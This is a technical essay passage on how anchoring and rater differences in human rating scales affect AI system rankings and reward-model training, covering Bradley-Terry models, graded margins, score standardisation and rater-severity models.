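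Such an experiment would be cheap. Researchers could have people rate 20 chatbot answers of ordinary quality from 1 ("poor") to 7 ("good"). A week later, they would randomly assign the raters to four groups and have them score the same answers again. For the first group, 7 would now mean "the best answer you can imagine". For the second, 1 would mean "the worst answer you can imagine". The third group would read a real answer, much better than the 20, and be told that it counts as a 7. The fourth would get the original instructions again, to show how much scores change with repetition alone. Each rater should see the answers in a different random order, as Mathur and colleagues recommend.

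If the scale stretches, scores should fall in the first and third groups, rise in the second, and move closer together in all three. If people merely become stricter or more lenient, the averages should change but the gaps between scores should not. The third group would also show whether an imagined answer has the same effect as a real one, as Hunt reported in 1941 for other materials.

The number of raters matters more than the number of answers, because each rater's strictness affects all their scores. Suppose the change from the first session to the second varies between people with a standard deviation of one point. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point shift between two groups, the researchers would need about 63 people in each, or roughly 250 in total. That is more than three times as many as Santhanam and colleagues had, but fewer than took part in the original speech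 test.

To find out whether the raters' opinions had changed too, the researchers could ask how much editing each answer needs, or have raters choose between each answer and something outside the set, such as ten minutes with a search engine. Having raters compare the 20 answers with each other wouldn't be enough, because they would make the same choices if all the answers had come to seem worse by the same amount.

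## 2022 to 2026: what shifted ratings do to reward models and rankings

Developers mostly use ratings of AI outputs to rank systems or to train reward models, so what matters in practice is whether a moved anchor changes the ranking or the training. Take the seven-point scale again, with the bottom fixed at a latent value of 2:

rating = 1 + 6 × (*s* − 2) / (*high* − 2)

Moving *high* from 8 to 14 doesn't reverse any rater's ordering of the answers, but rounding can create ties. For example, two answers with latent values of 6.0 and 6.8 are rated 5 and 6 before the change, and both are rated 3 after it.

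Averaging scores that contain ties like this can produce a wrong ranking. Suppose a steady system's answers always have a latent value of 6.8, while an uneven system's answers have a latent value of 5.2 half the time and 7.2 the other half.

| | Steady system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Average latent value | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Ratings when *high* is 8 | 6 | 4 and 6 |
| Average rating | 6 | 5 |
| Ratings when *high* is 14 | 3 | 3 and 4 |
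| Average rating | 3 | 3.5 |

With the remote anchor, the worse system ranks higher, even though one rater gave all the scores and never contradicted herself. More scores from her would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, prove that averages of whole-number ratings put two systems in the wrong order if rounding favours the worse one by more than the true difference between them. Rounding can't shift the comparison by more than one category, so only systems of similar quality can be misordered. But a category covers 1 latent unit when *high* is 8 and 2 units when it is 14, so a remote anchor means more pairs of systems can be misordered. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, which make rounding errors tiny. The errors also tend to cancel if each system's answers vary widely in quality.

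### Raters who agree and averages that don't

When several raters share the work, average scores can reverse the order of two systems even without rounding. Suppose every output has a latent value of 7 if it comes from system X and 6 if it comes from system Y. A generous rater, whose range ends at 8, scores X's outputs 6 and Y's 5. A strict rater, whose range ends at 14, scores them 3.5 and 3. Both prefer X, but if the strict rater happens to give 80 per cent of X's scores and the generous rater 80 per cent of Y's, X averages 4.0 and Y averages 4.6.

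| | Generous rater | Strict rater | Average of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 6 (20% of scores) | 3.5 (80%) | 4.0 |
| System Y | 5 (80%) | 3 (20%) | 4.6 |

The order flips as soon as these shares pass two-thirds.

Large samples and random assignment largely solve this problem. If a coin toss decides which rater gives each score, the expected averages are 4.75 for X and 4 for Y. With one score per system, Y still scores higher 25 per cent of the time. With ten scores each, that falls to 6 per cent, and with 100 it almost never happens.

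Random assignment helps a little even when each rater scores only one output. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) considers two reviewers who each score a single item, on scales that may differ in any way. Rankings are useless because neither reviewer has two items to rank, and picking the item with the higher score may be no better than a coin toss. With the two raters above, X leads by 3 points if the strict rater scores Y, but trails by 1.5 if the strict rater scores X.

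But X's lead in the first case is bigger than its deficit in the second, as it must be when both raters prefer X. Suppose someone picks the higher-scoring output with a probability of 50 per cent plus 5 percentage points for each point of difference in score. They will correctly pick X 65 per cent of the time in the first case and 42.5 per cent in the second, an average of 53.75 per cent. The scores therefore contain some information about quality even if nobody knows how the two scales differ.

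Rankings of systems are much more repeatable when the same rater judges every system's output for a given input than when outputs are assigned to raters by chance. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, using nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations by professional translators. They repeatedly drew smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often a second study kept the order of every pair of systems that had differed reliably in the first. For English to German, this happened about twice as often when one rater judged all the translations of a document as when any rater could judge any translation. Giving each rater equal numbers of outputs from every system, but from different documents, usually helped less. A rater can be stricter about some kinds of text than others, which can distort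 the comparison between systems unless the same rater judges every system's translation of the same document.

They also found that, for a fixed budget, rating twice as many documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating each document twice. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) uses the same matching to compare rating formats. The same three raters judged each translation in all three formats, so different raters can't explain the differences between formats.

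However, random assignment can't remove a shift that all raters share, such as the drop in ratings when a new instruction defines 7 as "the best answer imaginable". Systems in the same test will keep their order, apart from the effects of rounding, but they will all look worse than equally good systems tested under the old instruction.

A reward model trained on the new scores would also give rewards about half as far apart. Developers usually subtract a penalty when training moves a model away from its starting point, and halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling that penalty. The model would change less than intended unless the developer rescales the rewards first.

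Raters are often not assigned at random either, since programmers are better placed to rate answers about code and lawyers to rate answers about law. If the programmers' range ends at 14 and the lawyers' at 8, an improvement of 2 latent units raises the rating by 1 point for code and 2 points for law. A model trained to maximise its average reward would then gain more from improving its legal answers, even though the raters would think equally well of both improvements. More ratings from the same programmers and lawyers wouldn't change this.

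### The Bradley-Terry model

Asking raters to choose between two outputs avoids most of these problems. To turn choices into rewards, developers usually use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward *r*, and the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B is

σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If A's reward is 0.5 higher, it is 62 per cent, and if A's is 2 higher, it is 88 per cent. To train a reward model, developers adjust it until the following quantity, called the loss, is as small as possible on average:

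loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

The gradient, or slope of the loss, determines how strongly training on a pair pushes the two rewards apart. When the chosen answer's reward is higher by 0.5, the loss is 0.47 and the gradient is 0.38. When it is higher by 2, the loss is 0.13 and the gradient is 0.12, because the reward model already predicts the choice well.

A choice between two outputs has no top category, so it no longer matters whether the strict rater or the generous one judges the pair. A shared shift in how people use numbers has no effect either. Choices can still change if people's tastes change, as happened with the faces in Wedell and Pettibone's experiment.

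### What plain choices leave out

The Bradley-Terry model predicts choices only from differences between rewards, so the rewards have no natural zero. If raters compare only answers to the same prompt, adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predicted choices. The choices therefore can't show whether the better of two answers is good.

For the safety data in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, raters chose between two answers and recorded whether each was safe. Only the preferred answer was safe in 18 per cent of the pairs, both were safe in 47 per cent, and both were unsafe in 35 per cent. The choices alone would not distinguish these three cases. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues let Nvidia's raters say that neither answer was valid, but left those judgments out of the training data.

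One way to connect prompts is to compare answers to different prompts, such as a poem and a piece of code. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that these comparisons trained better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, especially when the answers to each prompt were very similar. But the experiments used an existing reward model instead of human judgments, and people may find it much harder to say whether a poem is better than a piece of code.

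Choices also don't show how much better one answer is than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. One model fixes a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, which is worth 100 units to the developer. Another model has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons but is clearly worse overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only choices can always find the best model, because the same choices can be consistent with different models being best.

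In principle, the Bradley-Terry model can infer the size of a difference from how often people agree about it. But almost everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model would give both differences about the same reward gap. Most datasets also contain only one judgment of each pair, which can't show how often people agree.

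Whitfill and Slocum instead asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. Each judgment took only about 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on choices. That is weak evidence for the method, since training on amounts should help a model predict amounts. Training on amounts also improved results on benchmarks of human preference, which is more persuasive.

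As in the pain trials that used Swiss francs, the same sum can mean more to one person than to another, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This corrects for a rater who is generous with imaginary money, but it also shrinks the amounts of a rater who happened to get pairs with large differences.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky worry about systems that usually win but sometimes fail badly, and suggest asking people to compare whole systems. Each person reads outputs from two systems, then estimates the probability that they would prefer one system to the other. In a test with stories by people and by GPT-3 models of different sizes, this method recovered all five preferences the researchers expected, while average scores on a five-point scale recovered two.

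One result taken as a failure of the scale is that human stories scored below the largest model's. But *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* also found low scores for reference texts, so the raters may simply have liked the human stories less.

### How graded preferences bring the anchors back

Asking raters how much better the chosen answer is recovers some of the missing information, but then they need to know what counts as "significantly better". Meta used these grades in *Llama 2* by adding a margin *m* to the loss:

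loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected) − *m*)

A stronger stated preference gets a larger margin, so the chosen answer's reward must lead by more to produce the same loss. Meta tried a set of small margins and a set of large ones. The table shows their effect on a pair where the chosen answer's reward leads by 0.5.

| Grade | Small margin | Loss | Gradient | Large margin | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
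| Significantly better | 1 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 3 | 2.58 | 0.92 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 2 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Suppose new guidelines illustrate "significantly better" with an extreme example, and a rater who used to give a pair that grade now grades it "better". She still prefers the same response, but with the small margins the loss drops from 0.97 to 0.78 and the gradient from 0.62 to 0.54, so training on the pair pushes the two rewards apart about 13 per cent less strongly.

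The words raters choose can also change the trained rewards, even when the votes split the same way. If four out of five raters prefer answer A, the plain Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when A's reward is 1.39 higher than the other answer's. With the small margins, the loss is smallest at a lead of 1.87 if all five raters call their preferred answer "better", and at 2.15 if they all call it "significantly better".

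Wang and colleagues also tried multiplying the plain loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. Moving a pair from the top grade to the middle one reduces its influence by a third, so this method can be more sensitive to a moved anchor than margins are.

The grades do contain information. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 80.7 per cent of the helpfulness pairs they graded "significantly better", but on only 54.7 per cent of those they graded "negligibly better" or were unsure about. Meta reported that margins improved accuracy, mainly for pairs with clear differences, but that larger margins pushed rewards toward the extremes.

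*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin term from its reward model's loss because it helped less as the amount of data grew. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to reduce graded preferences to plain choices. This discards how strongly a rater preferred one response, but the rater's idea of "significantly better" no longer affects the reward model.

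### Scores or choices as training data

In theory, accurate scores are more informative than choices, because two scores are enough to work out which output the rater would choose. Choices are therefore better only if people make them more reliably than they give scores. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports that, across a variety of tasks, single scores were often considerably noisier than single comparisons.

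*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that, for large samples with equal numbers of judgments, whether ratings or pairwise comparisons work better depends on how noisy each format is and how widely the items vary in quality. It doesn't depend on the number of items or judgments. But this analysis treats errors as random noise, whereas an anchor that all raters share pushes their scores in the same direction.

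Wang and colleagues compared scores with preferences directly, using 7,118 pairs of answers. Raters first scored both answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and by how much. They trained reward models from the same base model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each require the reward model to give the better of two answers the higher reward.

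| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Plain choices | 91.5 |
| Choices with margins | 91.5 |
| Choices weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Scores first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

Scores did slightly better than plain choices, and the combination did best. Differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be due to chance with this number of tasks, so scores and weighted choices did about equally well.

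The setup favoured scores because raters saw both answers while scoring. This made each score partly a comparison, and a strict rater gives both answers low scores, so the difference between them is kept. Scores might do worse in a project where raters see one answer at a time. RewardBench also only tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, so its results can't show whether training on scores helps the model recognise that both are bad.

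Choices between answers captured differences that the scores missed, as raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Raters agreed only moderately on the direction and strength of their preferences (0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Wang and colleagues raised this to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropping pairs with widely scattered or balanced judgments. This filtering removes some judgments from raters with unusual ideas of "much better", but it also removes honest disagreement.

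### Standardising each rater's scores

Standardising each rater's scores by that rater's own average and standard deviation is a simple correction, and it works for systems X and Y above. If each system has the same number of scores, X's average becomes 0.8 and Y's −0.8, so X is ahead again even with the uneven assignment. Riley and colleagues found that standardising helped most when raters had very unequal workloads or could get more outputs from some systems than from others. When one rater judged all the translations of a document, the gain was usually modest.

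Standardising works for X and Y because both raters judged both systems and used the same kind of scale. In *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, Knowles and Lo (2024) studied raters who had all scored the same 100 or so translated sentences with a slider from 0 to 100. One never went below 52, some kept close to the tick marks, and others put most of their scores near the two ends. Standardising gives every rater's scores the same average and spread, but it doesn't change the shape of their distribution.

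One rater scored every sentence between 83 and 87, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Standardising these scores turns a one-point difference into 1.3 standard deviations. One point may be only six pixels on the screen, so standardising can make a slight mouse movement look like a strong opinion.

Batches of unequal quality are a problem here too. A translation that scores 60 gets a z-score of −1.22 if the other two in its batch score 70 and 80, but +0.46 if they score 70 and 20. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, found in simulations that including a very good or very bad system can change how the others rank.

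Some organisers standardise each batch separately, which can change the order of a rater's scores. In the most extreme case Knowles and Lo found, the rank correlation between a rater's original and standardised scores was 0.76. Standardising all of a rater's scores together avoids this problem, but does not solve the problem of unequal batches.

### Shared reference items

If every rater scores a common set of items, differences between their averages and standard deviations on that set can't be due to the quality of the items. Knowles and Lo recommend using each rater's average and standard deviation on the set to standardise the rest of that rater's scores. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* uses a similar set to make scores comparable between languages, where no rater could judge all the translations. MUSHRA applies the same idea to audio, and anchoring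 vignettes apply it to surveys.

The more each person rates, the smaller the share of their work the common set takes up. In the 2022 data, the typical English–Japanese rater scored 800 sentences after the common set, so the set made up about a ninth of their work. The typical English–Chinese rater scored 3,600 after it, so the set made up less than 3 per cent.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on a proof by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier to argue that ratings can be averaged only if raters share a scale, agree on which outputs are best and worst, and give those outputs the same values. Agreeing on one reference isn't enough, because raters can still stretch the rest of the scale differently. In translation, a correct and an incorrect version may serve as the two ends of the scale. For stories or conversation, many excellent answers have little in common, and raters may not agree that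 any particular one deserves the top score.

A common set also stops being valid if a rater shifts her scale after seeing much better or worse outputs, because her earlier scores on the set no longer describe how she uses the scale. Knowles and Lo found that raters used the slider in much the same way in later batches, but they couldn't test whether a change in quality would shift the raters' scores. Repeating a few items from the common set later would help detect such a shift.

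Rescaling cannot fix disagreement about which outputs are better. The typical correlation between two English–Japanese raters' orderings of the sentences they both rated was only 0.25, and for English–Chinese it was 0.14.

### Learning where each rater draws the line

A different approach is to estimate the boundaries between categories from the data. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, do this for graded preferences. Their model divides the line of reward differences with a series of thresholds and learns the thresholds and the rewards together:

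P(grade *k* or lower) = σ(threshold *k* − difference in reward)

If raters become reluctant to call anything "much better", the threshold for that grade can rise while the rewards stay the same. With hand-set margins, the developer would have to notice the change and choose new margins.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on two of Nvidia's datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. Their best method beat all three hand-set alternatives in 7 of the 12 comparisons. Beating the best of three alternatives that often is respectable, but the result is less consistent than their summary suggests.

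A second test, which shifted between a quarter and all of the training labels by one grade, is more relevant to moved anchors. The average RewardBench score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. The learned thresholds seem to compensate for most of a shared shift, though a fall to 0.808 would erase most of the method's lead over margins with the same base model and data.

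Their thresholds are the same for all raters, so they can't correct for a strict rater and a generous one. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, describe a model from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model, that includes the rater:

log (P(category *k*) / P(category *k* − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold *k*

Each item has a quality, each question about it has a difficulty, and each rater has a severity. If the terms other than severity add up to 1, a rater with a severity of 0 is 2.7 times as likely to choose the higher category as the lower one, while a rater with a severity of 1 is equally likely to choose either.

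Sachdeva and Boudol apply the model to 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness, so "quality" here means how hateful a comment is. More than 200 people had rated each of 70 comments, which helps connect raters who otherwise saw different ones. Without such connections, the model couldn't distinguish a strict rater with good items from a generous rater with bad ones.

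A single severity number can describe a scale whose category boundaries have all shifted up or down by the same amount, but not one whose boundaries have moved farther apart. The next table shows where two raters on the seven-point scale switch from one category to the next.

| Boundary between | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 | 5 and 6 | 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *high* = 8 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
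| *high* = 14 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

To correct for this stretching, the model needs separate thresholds for each rater, and therefore many more ratings from each of them. Even then, some thresholds may be impossible to find. If no output is better than 8, the rater whose range ends at 14 never gives more than a 4, so no one can tell from her scores where she would switch from 5 to 6. The model also treats her thresholds as fixed while she works.

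Even so, estimating thresholds can reveal a faulty scale that measuring agreement between raters would miss. When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine AI models rate the comments, the models agreed fairly well about violence (0.758, where 1 is perfect). But the thresholds for that question were out of order, so a step up the scale did not reliably mean more violent content. The thresholds for the question about genocide hadn't worked for human raters either, so the dataset's creators had merged its five answers into two.

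### Scoring against written criteria

Written criteria can spare raters from imagining a perfect output. The translators in Riley and colleagues' study marked each error and labelled it major or minor, and a formula turned the marks into a score. But the labels still depended on judgment, and two people who rated the same translations often produced very different scores, apparently because one labelled errors major that the other labelled minor. If a major error deducts 5 points and a minor one deducts 1, a translation with four errors loses 20 points from a rater who calls them all major and 4 from a rater who calls them all minor.

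Criteria also miss differences that nobody thought to list, as with the legal rubrics on which most comparisons ended in a tie. Adding an overall score would capture some of those differences, but raters would again have to decide what the top of the scale means.

How systems rank can also depend on the criteria raters use. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had the same raters mark errors and score accuracy and fluency, then compared the two resulting rankings with those from other protocols. The rankings were so inconsistent that it was hard to say which system was best. The rating format may not be the only reason, because the protocols also differed in the raters' qualifications and how much time they had.
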